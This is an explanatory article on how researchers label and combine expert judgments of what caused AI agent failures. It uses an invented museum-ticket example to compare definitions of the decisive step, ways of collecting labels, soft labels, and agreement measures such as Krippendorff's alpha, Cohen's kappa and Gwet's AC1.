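# Combining expert labels of AI failure causes when the experts influence each other

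## How experts label the causes of AI failures

Failure attribution means identifying which component, step, or kind of error caused an AI system to fail. Most of these systems are agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps and calls tools such as a web search. Some systems divide the task among several agents with different roles. When such a system returns a wrong answer, its developers cannot tell from the answer alone what to change, so someone has to read the record of the run and judge what caused the failure.

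Judging what caused an AI agent to fail is hard. A conventional program usually stops with an error message where it breaks, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. The record may run to hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing it by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Researchers who want reliable answers therefore ask more than one expert, and the experts often name different causes.

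### The trace

A trace is the ordered record of an AI system's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects failed runs in which every step lists the component that acted, its full input, its output, and the log of any tool it called. Each trace also includes the task instruction, the prompts and tools of every agent, and a description of the system's design. Many traces contain much less. A log of outputs alone shows the order of events but not the input each component received, which an expert often needs to assign blame.

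Some recording tools store a run as a tree instead of a list. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) analyses traces in which each agent's activity branches into smaller units called spans, such as one call to a model or one use of a tool. Annotators of such traces attach their labels to spans.

Outsiders usually have no trace. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a way to label the technical causes of cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The annotators start from articles and other public reports, so they have to infer much of what a trace would have shown.

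The example from here on is an invented run in which a user asks a system of three agents what an adult ticket to a city museum costs. The museum charges 15 euros, but the system answers 12.

| Step | Component | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The user's question | Sent the search agent to a travel blog, although the museum has its own website |
| 2 | Search agent | The planner's instruction | Opened a blog page dated three years ago and reported a price of 12 euros |
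| 3 | Verifier | The draft answer and the blog page | Found that the two matched and approved the answer |

Three experts read this trace. Ada blames the planner because the blog was a poor source and the museum's own site would have shown the correct price. Ben thinks a blog can be right about a price, and he blames the search agent for ignoring the date on this page. Cora blames the verifier because it was supposed to stop wrong answers but checked this one only against the page it came from. The three agree on every event in the trace but differ on which one to call the cause.

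### What a label contains

An annotator is a person or model that assigns labels, and an expert is an annotator with relevant professional experience. Models now do some of this labeling, and they can label far more than a panel of people could. For example, in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 chatbot conversations.

The simplest label names the responsible component, as Ada, Ben and Cora each did. The component can be a separate agent or, as Chen and colleagues also use the term, the planning or tool-using part of a single agent, since each part makes decisions that can go wrong. This label is coarse because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an annotator can name the right agent but the wrong step.

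A finer label names the decisive step, which is the one the annotator holds responsible for the failure. Researchers define this step differently, and in the museum run their definitions give different answers. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts a mistake as decisive if the run would have succeeded had the mistaken action been replaced with a correct one and the later steps allowed to adjust. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Correcting any of the three steps would plausibly have produced the right price, so under this definition the planner's step is decisive. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. A mistake is still recoverable if a later component has the duty to catch it, so under their definition the decisive step is the verifier's, because it let the mistake through.

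Both rules pick out one step per run, but *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the run may contain other poor steps besides the one annotators marked as decisive.

A third kind of label gives the category of error. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into nine categories, including inventing information, making an invalid tool call, misreading a tool's output, and forming a plan that does not fit what the user wanted, and assigns exactly one category to the decisive step. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) arranges its categories as a tree with three main branches: errors of reasoning, errors of planning and coordination, and faults in the surrounding software. Its annotators label every error they find in a trace with its location, category, evidence, a description and a rating of its impact.

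Whether two experts agree about a failure can depend on whether they were asked for its category or its step. Ada and Ben might both write "poor information retrieval", a category in the TRAIL tree, while Ada attaches it to step 1 and Ben to step 2.

The last option is to let an annotator name several causes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had experts record, for every step of a run, whether it contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should ideally have done. They then ranked the steps by the share of experts who had marked each one as contributing. With this form, Ada might well have marked all three steps of the museum run, which would have removed some of her apparent disagreement with Ben and Cora. Pittaras and McGregor also allow several causes per incident, and their annotators tag each cause as "known" or "potential"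 to distinguish confident findings from informed guesses.

A set of causes preserves more of the expert's opinion than a single label does, but it is harder to act on because a developer with limited time still has to choose which component to fix first.

### Four ways to collect labels

The team behind the museum system could collect labels from all three experts in four ways, which differ in what each expert knows about the others' opinions when writing down a label.

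The team can send the trace to Ada, Ben and Cora separately and collect a blind label from each, meaning a label from someone who has not seen any other annotator's label for the same case. The experts in the study by In and colleagues worked this way. Ada, Ben and Cora can work in parallel, and the team learns that they split three ways, but not what to do about the split.

The experts can also work one after another, with earlier labels visible. Ada goes first and labels the trace "planner, step 1". Ben sees Ada's label before giving his own, and Cora sees both. Ben's and Cora's labels are exposed labels, meaning that each comes from someone who has seen at least one other annotator's label for the same case. The order now matters because only the first expert works blind. Teams often adopt this procedure unintentionally, by using a shared spreadsheet or having a second reviewer check the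 first one's work. It also saves time. For the TRAIL traces, Deshpande and colleagues put a first labelling at 30 to 40 minutes and a check of existing labels at about 20.

In the third procedure, the experts first label blind, and the team then shows them the group's overall answer and invites them to revise. For example, in a panel of ten, six experts might blame the planner, three the search agent, and only Cora the verifier. Cora sees these totals, without names or arguments, and may keep the original label or change it. The team can then compare each expert's blind and exposed labels.

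Pure cases of this are hard to find in failure attribution. The closest is a step in Potts and Sudhof's study, where model annotators worked from a short report on where three models had agreed and disagreed. The report covered intermediate signals, such as a user expressing frustration, not the final labels.

Finally, the experts can discuss their labels. Ben hears Ada's label and reasons, and can respond to them. Somebody may point out a detail that the others missed, such as the date on the blog page. Discussion is one form of adjudication, which means settling a disagreement by talking it through or by having another expert decide. Zhang and colleagues discussed their uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. A discussion produces an exposed label, usually a single one for the whole group. The team also has blind labels only if the experts wrote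 them down before the discussion began.

Real projects mix these procedures, most often with a blind first round followed by discussion. Annotators can also be influenced in ways that the word "exposed" does not cover. Under Pittaras and McGregor's scheme, an annotator can look up the labels of similar past incidents before judging a new one. The new label still counts as blind because the earlier labels belong to other incidents, but they may well influence it.

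### What the labels are for

The oldest use of cause labels is to guide repairs. Developers test a system, trace its failures to a component, change that component and test again. Zhang and colleagues describe attribution as the step in this cycle that guides the improvement. Based on Ada's label, the museum system's developers would write instructions that make the planner prefer official sources. Based on Ben's, they would add a check of page dates, and based on Cora's, they would build a verifier that consults a second source. When experts mark several causes, developers can use the number of experts who marked each one to decide what to fix first, which is how In and colleagues intend their ranking to be used.

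Researchers also use expert labels to test automatic diagnosis. Because reading traces by hand is slow, they have built methods to automate it. Many of these methods ask a language model, called a judge, to read the trace and identify what caused the failure. Others, as surveyed in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), change a suspected step, rerun the system from there and check whether the failure goes away. To evaluate a method, researchers usually compare its answers with labels they assume are correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that most methods also rely on these labels for training.

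Researchers can build test cases without asking experts to find the cause of each failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes a large collection, Who&When Pro, whose builders took successful runs, planted an error in each, and kept the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known. This method works for building tests, but it doesn't help find the cause of a failure that has already happened in ordinary use.

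The third use of cause labels is to count causes across many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, distinguish the analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis across incidents, which looks for recurring causes. Analysis across incidents needs a common set of categories, and it can inform people who did not work on the systems involved, such as regulators, standards bodies and developers of similar products. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the purpose of the database is to make similar incidents less likely.

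### What a wrong consensus would cost

Suppose the verifier is the part that most needs repair, because it approves anything that matches its source, but all three experts settle on the planner. The developers rewrite the planner's instructions. The system now answers the museum question correctly, so the repair appears to have worked, but the verifier still approves stale pages when the search agent finds them.

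If the wrong label enters a test set, a judge that correctly blames the verifier loses a point. A judge trained on the label learns to blame planners. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) warns that judges can also learn surface cues that happen to predict the experts' labels, and then blame the wrong step in runs where those cues do not hold.

Labelling errors also distort counts of failure causes. Madvil and colleagues found a TRAIL trace in which a model kept sending malformed requests to the same page-scrolling tool. Annotators attributed the error to the tool in two steps and to the model in the next two, although the fault was the same each time. The researchers caution that systematic biases in labelling may skew the distribution of error types. In this trace, the mistake was noticeable because the labels were inconsistent. If the annotators had blamed the tool every time, the counts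 would have indicated a broken tool, with no sign of the mistake, and engineers could have spent weeks on code that was working.

A wrong consensus can do more harm than an open disagreement. When Ada, Ben and Cora give three different answers, the developers know to look again. If Ben and Cora saw Ada's label first and went along with it, the file shows three votes for the planner, which looks like strong evidence but may reflect only Ada's judgment.

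When several experts label the cause of an AI failure, two questions arise. The first is how to combine labels that disagree when nobody can look up the correct answer. The second is how seeing other experts' labels affects an expert's own. The second question matters for the first because three matching labels are stronger evidence when three people reached them separately.

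## Why experts disagree, and whether there is one right answer

Before the museum team can combine the labels from Ada, Ben and Cora, it has to know why they disagree. If two of the experts misread the trace, the third is right and the team has to find out who that is. If all three read it correctly but mean different things by "cause", a vote won't resolve the disagreement. Experts also disagree because the trace leaves out a fact they need, because the categories on the form overlap, or because the failure had several causes. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, even though they can all produce the same three labels.

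### Mistakes, gaps in the record and vague categories

Experts can easily make mistakes when labelling a long trace. One run that Barke and colleagues labelled contains 22 separate errors, including a long series of failed attempts by the same web-browsing agent to find information for a particular date. An expert can skip one of these attempts or lose track of which came first. Asking more experts helps with such mistakes, since people working separately will rarely all skip the same step.

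Adding experts helps much less when the log lacks the relevant fact. Chen and colleagues examined Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection of 184 failed runs, whose logs contain what each component wrote but not what it received. They concluded that developers cannot reliably attribute the failure from such logs in at least 21% of the runs, or about 39.

Suppose the log of the museum run records only that the verifier approved the price of 12 euros. If the verifier had the blog page, it ignored a date that should have cast doubt on the price. If it received only the draft answer, it had nothing to check the price against, and the fault lies in how the system passes information along. The log doesn't show which of these happened, so two experts who guess differently will disagree about the cause, and a majority vote can't establish which guess is right.

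Chen and colleagues also measured how the missing material affects an automatic judge's accuracy. With complete traces, a judge built on GPT-4o identified the decisive step in 30% of runs and the responsible component in 66%. Without the components' inputs and the system description, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. Human experts working from incomplete traces lack the same information, though they may be better at filling the gaps.

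Some of the facts are not in any trace. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to visit the websites an agent had used and check whether the information was missing there or the agent had failed to retrieve it. An expert who makes the same check a few months later may find that the page has changed.

Vague categories cause a more superficial disagreement. In the museum run, the search agent reported a price and left out the date of the page. Barke and colleagues' category "invention of new information" includes omitting relevant information, and their category "misinterpretation of tool output" includes using only part of an output, so two experts could agree on everything that happened and still choose different categories.

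To prevent this, Barke and colleagues wrote a short list of yes/no questions for each category. One question under "invention" is whether the claim is absent from all the evidence the agent had. The date was on the page, so the answer is no, and "misinterpretation" fits better. Three annotators separately labelled 30 traces with these categories, and their mean Cohen's kappa was 0.89. Kappa measures agreement between two annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

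Careful wording can therefore remove much of this disagreement, at least with nine broad categories. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether AI incident categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative.

### Three definitions of the decisive step

Experts with a complete trace and a clear form may still disagree about what makes a step decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run, rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In symbols, let Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds, and let τ′ be the failed run τ with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted. The mistake is decisive if

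Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

and the label goes to the smallest such t. All three steps of the museum run qualify, so it goes to step 1.

The tie-breaking rule guarantees a single answer. *ReCast* also picks the earliest decisive error, which makes the root cause unique "by definition".

The two versions differ on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", whereas in *ReCast* the system continues from the corrected step and may go wrong again. If the museum's search agent misreads prices on every website, the run in *ReCast* would still fail after the planner was corrected, so step 1 would not be decisive. Zhang and colleagues would still count step 1 as decisive, because they assume the later steps are correct.

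Chen and colleagues define the point where failure becomes inevitable as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. In the museum run, that is the verifier's step, but if there were no verifier, the search agent would be responsible for the same stale price.

This matches how developers divide up work, but the labels depend heavily on what counts as "feasible". A capable agent could start over at almost any point, and counting that as feasible would push every label towards the end of the run. Chen and colleagues limit this by considering whether a later component has an explicit duty to catch the error. In practice their labels don't drift to the end, and in the two systems with a fixed, hand-built design, the decisive steps cluster early.

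Barke and colleagues have their annotators mark every failure in a run and then pick the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. Chen and colleagues instead consider whether the system still *could* have recovered. The agent did not recover from any error in the museum run, so the critical step under Barke and colleagues' rule is the first error in the chain. For Ada that is step 1. Ben does not think using a blog was an error, so for him it is step 2. Barke and colleagues also use the phrase "first unrecoverable failure", and an expert who took "unrecoverable" literally would choose step 3.

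| Definition | Decisive step in the museum run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step 1, planner | Earliest error whose correction would rescue the run |
| Chen and colleagues | Step 3, verifier | Last chance to stop the stale price |
| Barke and colleagues | Step 1, or step 2 if using a blog was no error | Earliest error from which the system did not recover |

Barke and colleagues found a real run on which the definitions lead to different labels. The Who&When label is step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not reliably open the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues chose step 33. By then the system had handed the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded a PDF to one location and then tried to open a file that did not exist. They regard the problem at step 3 as an error the system recovered from.

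That is true, but it does not make the Who&When label wrong. If the browsing agent had opened the documents at step 3, the run might never have reached the error at step 33. Each label is defensible under its own definition. A project can end this kind of disagreement by choosing one definition and writing it down. The choice depends on what the labels are for, so studying the trace further will not settle it.

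### Failures with several causes

The museum run failed only because all three components made errors, so correcting any one of them would have been enough. In other failures, no single correction is enough. Suppose the user had also asked for the opening hours, and the system got those wrong through an unrelated error. Correcting only the price or only the hours would still leave a wrong answer. A search that corrects one step at a time and reruns the system from there would therefore find no decisive step.

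*DCFA* (2026) presents an automatic attribution method that handles such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This produces a single label, but it requires a way to grade partly wrong results, and the label omits one of two real errors.

Runs with multiple errors are more common in some systems than in others. Barke and colleagues' annotators marked 295 failures, almost seven per run, in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents for web and file tasks. At least two failures occurred in 68% of those runs. The annotators marked 55 failures, about 1.3 per run, in 42 runs of Flash, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services. Not every marked failure contributed to the bad outcome, but an expert who has to choose one cause has many more candidates in a Magentic-One run.

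Single-answer labelling is still common. On Who&When, *CoLFA* (2026), another automatic method, instructs its judge to select the earliest decisive mistake and ignore errors that the system later corrected.

### Rerunning the system with one step changed

Experts can sometimes test a claim about what would have happened if an agent had taken a different step. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failures in coding agents, annotators corrected the step they had labelled, left everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue from there. They wrote the correction without consulting the reference solution, because otherwise it could give the agent the answer.

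A successful rerun supports the label, but *TrajAudit* cautions that it shows only that the step lies on a causal path to the failure. The step need not be the only cause. In the museum run, all three experts' labels would probably pass this test. The test is more useful for rejecting a label. If the system still answers 12 euros after someone corrects the planner's instruction, that is evidence against Ada's label.

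Chance is a further problem, because a language model can respond differently each time to the same input. A run that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded anyway. A fair test therefore needs repeated reruns, some with the corrected action and some with the original action left in place:

effect of correcting step t = P(success with the correction) − P(success without it).

If the museum system succeeds in 9 of 10 reruns with the correction and 3 of 10 without it, the estimated effect is 0.6. That estimate is rough, with only ten runs on each side. Systems that use the live web are also harder to test this way, because the pages may have changed since the original run.

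Chen and colleagues found that many of the failures they studied came from the design of the whole system, and that even a good correction to one step often didn't make the task succeed. They therefore used a more modest test. A model proposes up to three suspect steps, the replay steers the agent away from each suspected mistake, and the method checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and in identifying the responsible component only from 65.9% to 66.7%. They present the method as a check of local responsibility, which doesn't prove that the step caused the final failure.

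### Three experts label every step

The best evidence on how far experts differ comes from MP-Bench, a collection of 289 traces that In and colleagues assembled. Of these, 169 come from Magentic-One and average 33 steps, while the other 120 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average 8. The researchers interviewed candidates and checked their work on trial traces, then hired three experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI.

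The experts worked separately, and each spent about 115 hours labelling every step of all 289 traces. They received no guidance on what a good strategy would have looked like, because In and colleagues wanted each expert's own view.

Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

These figures make agreement look worse than it does from the position of a single expert. Take 1,000 flagged steps. The experts placed 162 × 3 + 278 × 2 + 561 × 1 = 1,603 flags on them. Each flag allows a comparison with two other experts, which makes 3,206 comparisons. On a step with three flags, each flag finds two experts who agree, and on a step with two flags, each finds one. The number of agreements is therefore 162 × 3 × 2 + 278 × 2 × 1 = 1,528, and

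1,528 / 3,206 ≈ 0.48.

When one expert flags a step, a given other expert also flags it about 48% of the time. If experts flagged only a few steps in each run and chose them at random, their flags would coincide far less often. How much less depends on the number of steps that nobody flagged, which the three percentages don't include.

In and colleagues take the spread as evidence that failure attribution depends on perspective. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so the two find fault with different steps. Some of the 56.1% surely reflects such differences in expectations. But the guidelines told the experts to mark every occurrence of a repeated failure, and it is easy to miss one in a run of 33 steps. A flag from only one expert may reflect an unusual standard, or it may mean that the other two overlooked the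 failure.

One way to tell these apart is to give the same expert the same trace again some weeks later, since differences between a person's own two attempts are mostly noise. When In and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models, repeated answers from one model disagreed much less than answers from different models, so chance alone does not explain the differences between models. The same may be true of people, but the human labels in MP-Bench cannot establish it.

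The form of the question also affects how much experts agree. MP-Bench's experts marked every wrong action, which leaves more room for differences in strictness than choosing one decisive step. Chen and colleagues drew most of their traces from the same two kinds of system, but gave annotators complete traces and a written definition. Their annotators' first-round agreement on the step was moderate to substantial, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64. The two results use different measures and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that part of the disagreement in MP-Bench comes from the open-ended task.

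### Ranking causes instead of choosing one

The ranking by In and colleagues orders steps by the share of experts who flagged them, so it keeps the disagreement and drops only the steps that nobody flagged. Suppose Ada flags all three steps of the museum run, Ben flags steps 2 and 3, and Cora flags only step 3. Step 3 (the verifier) then scores 3/3, step 2 (the search agent) 2/3, and step 1 (the planner) 1/3. These scores give an order for repairs, whereas the three components tied when each expert could name only one.

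The order ranks steps by how many experts see them as wrong, not by how much they mattered. All three experts might flag an obvious error that the system soon corrected and miss a subtle one that ruined the answer. Repairing the unanimously flagged steps first is a reasonable starting point, but rerunning the system with a step repaired would better show what the repair achieves.

In and colleagues also use the ranking to argue that automatic judges do poorly on single-answer benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing methods) more because of how the tests are designed than because of the models' ability. When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, one such benchmark, their best method found the decisive step in only 14.2% of runs. If several steps are defensible, a judge can be marked wrong for a good answer that differs from the recorded one.

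The evaluation on MP-Bench ran each model three times and ranked steps by how often the model named them. It then compared this ranking with the experts' using nDCG, a measure that gives more credit for placing widely flagged steps near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. On the Magentic-One traces, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the automatically assembled systems, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing.

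The models clearly do much better than chance, and the complaint about single-answer scoring is fair. The size of the scoring effect is harder to judge, because In and colleagues changed both the labels and the scoring, and also tested newer models than Zhang and colleagues had. A cleaner test would apply both scoring methods to the same answers to the same traces. Incomplete traces may also explain some of the poor performance. Chen and colleagues kept single-answer labels, and accuracy on the step rose from 17% to 30% once the judge could see complete traces.

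### Uncertain causes in the AI Incident Database

Experts who label public incidents have less information than experts who have a trace. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, notes that most incidents in the database lack detailed technical reports. Annotators who use Pittaras and McGregor's scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, therefore start with the information that is most often public. They first record what the system was for, such as translation, then how it was probably built, and finally what technical fault could explain the harm, since that fault is usually missing from the public record.

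The scheme has no fixed list of causes, so annotators can add new ones. They attach each label to passages in the news reports and explain their reasoning in a comment. They mark a cause as "known" only if they are nearly certain of it, and as "potential" if their confidence is at least above average.

In a first batch of 41 incidents, annotators marked 48.68% of labels as known and the rest as potential. These labels appear to cover goals and methods as well as causes. Since goals are nearly always known, the share of known causes was probably lower.

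The annotators gave each incident 3.78 technical causes on average, which may overstate how many things went wrong, because some of the causes may be rival explanations of which only one is true. Two causes can both be marked "potential" whether they are rivals or acted together, so a reader has to check the comments to tell which is meant.

The database also hosts other taxonomies, covering harms as well as causes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues consider having several taxonomies useful, since why an incident happened and whom it hurt are different questions. They add that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, which limits what anyone can learn by counting.

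### Noise around a truth, or information worth keeping

These practices reflect two views of what a label is. In the first view, each failure has a correct label, and each expert reports it with some error. Disagreement is noise, and the aim is to remove it through voting, discussion or a statistical model. Zhang and colleagues take this view when they describe their annotators' consensus as a way to reach the "actual ground truth".

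On the other view, experts can disagree because they hold different but equally reasonable standards, and a single label discards that information. This view, called perspectivism, comes from research on subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech, but In and colleagues argue that it also applies to technical diagnosis. Yet they screened applicants partly on whether their trial labels were correct, which would make little sense if every view were equally good.

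The usual way to preserve disagreement is a soft label, which records the share of experts who chose each answer. If six of ten experts blame the planner, three blame the search agent and one blames the verifier, the ordinary or "hard" label is "planner" and the soft label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). These shares add up to 1 because each expert names one cause. The shares in MP-Bench's ranking don't have to add up to 1, because an expert can flag many steps.

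The difference matters when someone trains or tests a judge. A common measure of error is cross-entropy,

L = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ,

where qₖ is the label's share for cause k, pₖ is the probability the judge gives it, and lower is better. Compare a judge that answers (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) with one that answers (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Against the hard label, the confident judge wins by 0.11 to 0.51. Against the soft label, the judge that matches the panel wins by 0.90 to 1.26. Training on hard labels therefore rewards confidence that the experts as a group did not have.

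If six of ten experts blame the planner, the soft label gives it a share of 0.6. This does not mean the planner caused the failure with 60% probability, because all ten experts may have been certain and those six may have been wrong in the same way. With three experts, the only possible shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so one careless label can change a share by 1/3. A soft label also leaves out how sure each expert was, which Pittaras and McGregor record with the marks "known" and "potential". If some experts copied others, the shares partly reflect that copying.

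Treating disagreement as noise works best when the question has a factual answer that can be determined from the trace, such as whether a tool call was malformed or a server timed out. It also works well for test runs in which researchers planted the error themselves. Once a project has fixed its definition of the decisive step, many other cases can be treated the same way, provided the trace is complete.

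Soft labels and ranked causes suit failures where experts agree on what happened but disagree on what each component should have done. Examples include planning decisions and runs in which several components could have prevented the same error. Public incidents often need a different approach because facts are missing. Experts' labels then differ more because of missing information than because of differing perspectives, so it is more accurate to list the possible causes and note how sure each expert is.

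Experts can disagree about a single run in ways that the team should handle differently. The blog page in the museum run was three years old, and the team should correct an expert who denies that. Whether a planner may send a search agent to a blog at all depends on what the developers expect of a planner. If Ada and Ben still disagree about that after reading the same complete trace, the team should keep both answers with their reasons, or decide what it wants planners to do.

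## Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

One disagreement over one museum run shows little about how consistently Ada, Ben and Cora label failures. To measure their consistency, the team has to give them a set of failures and count how often their labels match. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of failures on which two experts give the same label, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who choose between two causes by tossing coins will agree on about half the failures, and on more than half if both coins are weighted toward the same cause.

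Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A value below 0 is worse than chance. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories, and the formula is

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o, the observed disagreement, is how much the labels for the same failure differ. D_e, the expected disagreement, is how much two labels would differ if drawn at random from all the experts' labels, regardless of which failures they describe. An alpha of 0.60 means that the observed disagreement is 60% lower than the expected disagreement.

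### Ten failures and two experts

Suppose Ada and Ben label ten failures blind and choose between two causes, "planner" and "search agent". They agree on eight failures, five times on the planner and three times on the search agent, and disagree on two. Of their 20 labels, 12 are "planner" and 8 are "search agent".

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes a method that starts by counting pairs of labels in a coincidence table. Each failure's pair of labels enters the table twice, once in each order. A failure that both experts blame on the planner therefore adds 2 to the planner–planner cell. A failure on which they disagree adds 1 to each of the two off-diagonal cells that match their labels.

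| | Planner | Search agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Search agent** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The totals match the number of times the experts used each category, which is a useful check. The observed disagreement is the share of pairs off the diagonal:

D_o = (2 + 2) / 20 = 0.20.

For the expected disagreement, imagine drawing one of the 20 labels and then a second from the remaining 19. The chance of a planner label followed by a search-agent label is 12/20 × 8/19, and the reverse order is equally likely, so

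D_e = (12 × 8 + 8 × 12) / (20 × 19) = 192 / 380 ≈ 0.505,

alpha = 1 − 0.20 / 0.505 ≈ 0.60.

The 19 is there because a label can't form a pair with itself. This correction hardly matters with hundreds of failures, but with ten it changes the second decimal of alpha.

### More experts and missing labels

If Cora joins, each failure can have three labels and therefore six ordered pairs. Counting every pair fully would give a failure more influence simply because more people labelled it. Each pair from a failure with m labels instead counts as 1/(m − 1), so the failure adds m to the table, one for each label.

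If Ada and Ben blame a failure on the planner and Cora blames it on the search agent, two of the six pairs are planner–planner, two are planner–search agent and two are search agent–planner. Each pair counts as one half, so the failure adds 1 to each of those three cells. In a table with three causes, the museum run, on which all three experts differed, would add one half to each of the six off-diagonal cells.

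Missing labels need no special treatment. If Cora skips a failure, the labels from Ada and Ben still form pairs at full weight. If only one expert labels a failure, that label has nothing to pair with and is excluded from the calculation.

A team can therefore divide the items among its annotators and still compute alpha. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had six annotators look for faults in the reasoning behind 2,598 model answers. Two of the six labelled each answer, and the researchers computed alpha with the other four labels missing.

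In Krippendorff's example, four observers sort twelve items into five categories. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing and another is the only one for its item, which leaves 40 to compare. The observed disagreement is again 0.20, but alpha is 0.743, compared with 0.60 for Ada and Ben. Alpha is higher because the labels are spread over five categories, so two labels drawn at random would disagree 78% of the time.

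### When one cause dominates

Now suppose that Ada and Ben again agree on eight of ten failures, but 18 of their 20 labels are "planner" and only 2 are "search agent". All eight agreements must then be on the planner. The observed disagreement is still 0.20, while

D_e = (18 × 2 + 2 × 18) / 380 = 72 / 380 ≈ 0.189,

alpha = 1 − 0.20 / 0.189 ≈ −0.06.

Two labels drawn at random from this set would differ only 19% of the time, because nearly all of them are "planner". Ada and Ben differed 20% of the time, so they agreed slightly less often than random draws would. A high alpha is harder to get when one category dominates, which statisticians call the prevalence problem.

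This strikes many people as unfair to experts who agreed on 80% of the cases. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, defend the result. Labels are reliable if the annotators can tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, people can agree often without telling anything apart. What counts is whether they agree on the rare category. Let δ be the share of cases that both annotators put in the rare category, and ε half the share on which they disagree. If both are small and the annotators use the rare category equally often, then alpha is roughly

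δ / (δ + ε).

For Ada and Ben, δ is 0. Whenever one blamed the search agent, the other blamed the planner, so these ten failures provide no evidence that they can recognise a search-agent failure.

They also don't show that the experts can't. If one label had been different, so that Ada and Ben agreed on one of the two search-agent failures, alpha would have been 0.63. The remedy is to label more failures, including more that plausibly involve the search agent. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommends a sample in which each category occurs often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance.

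The effect also appears in large projects. When Chu and colleagues screened their questions, two people agreed on 91.0% of them, and alpha was 0.783. When annotators then judged whether each step of the models' reasoning was supported, they agreed at least 95.0% of the time, but alpha was only 0.726. About four fifths of the answers contained no unsupported steps, so "supported" was by far the most common label.

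### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Two other coefficients are common in work on AI failures. Both have the form

(p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_a is raw agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. They differ in how they estimate p_e.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement, p_e, from how often each annotator uses each label. If Ada and Ben each say "planner" in 60% of cases, p_e is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.58. In the lopsided example, if each of them blames the search agent once, p_e is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. If Ben instead gives both search-agent labels and Ada gives none, p_e falls to 0.80 and kappa rises to 0. Alpha is −0.06 in both cases because it pools the labels regardless of who gave them.

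Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to this property, arguing that Ben's greater readiness to blame the search agent is itself a disagreement and should not raise the score. Artstein and Poesio agree, and recommend alpha, when the aim is to find out whether other annotators could reproduce the labels. They see a use for kappa in other situations, because agreement between Ada, who tends to blame planners, and Ben, who tends to blame search agents, is more convincing than agreement between two people who both tend to blame planners. In practice the two coefficients rarely differ much, and the gap shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

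AC1 differs far more. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced it as a more stable alternative to kappa. For two categories,

p_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of labels in one of them. In the lopsided example π is 0.9, so p_e is only 0.18 and AC1 is 0.76.

| | 12 and 8 uses | 18 and 2 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
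| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Cohen's kappa, if both experts use each category equally often | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

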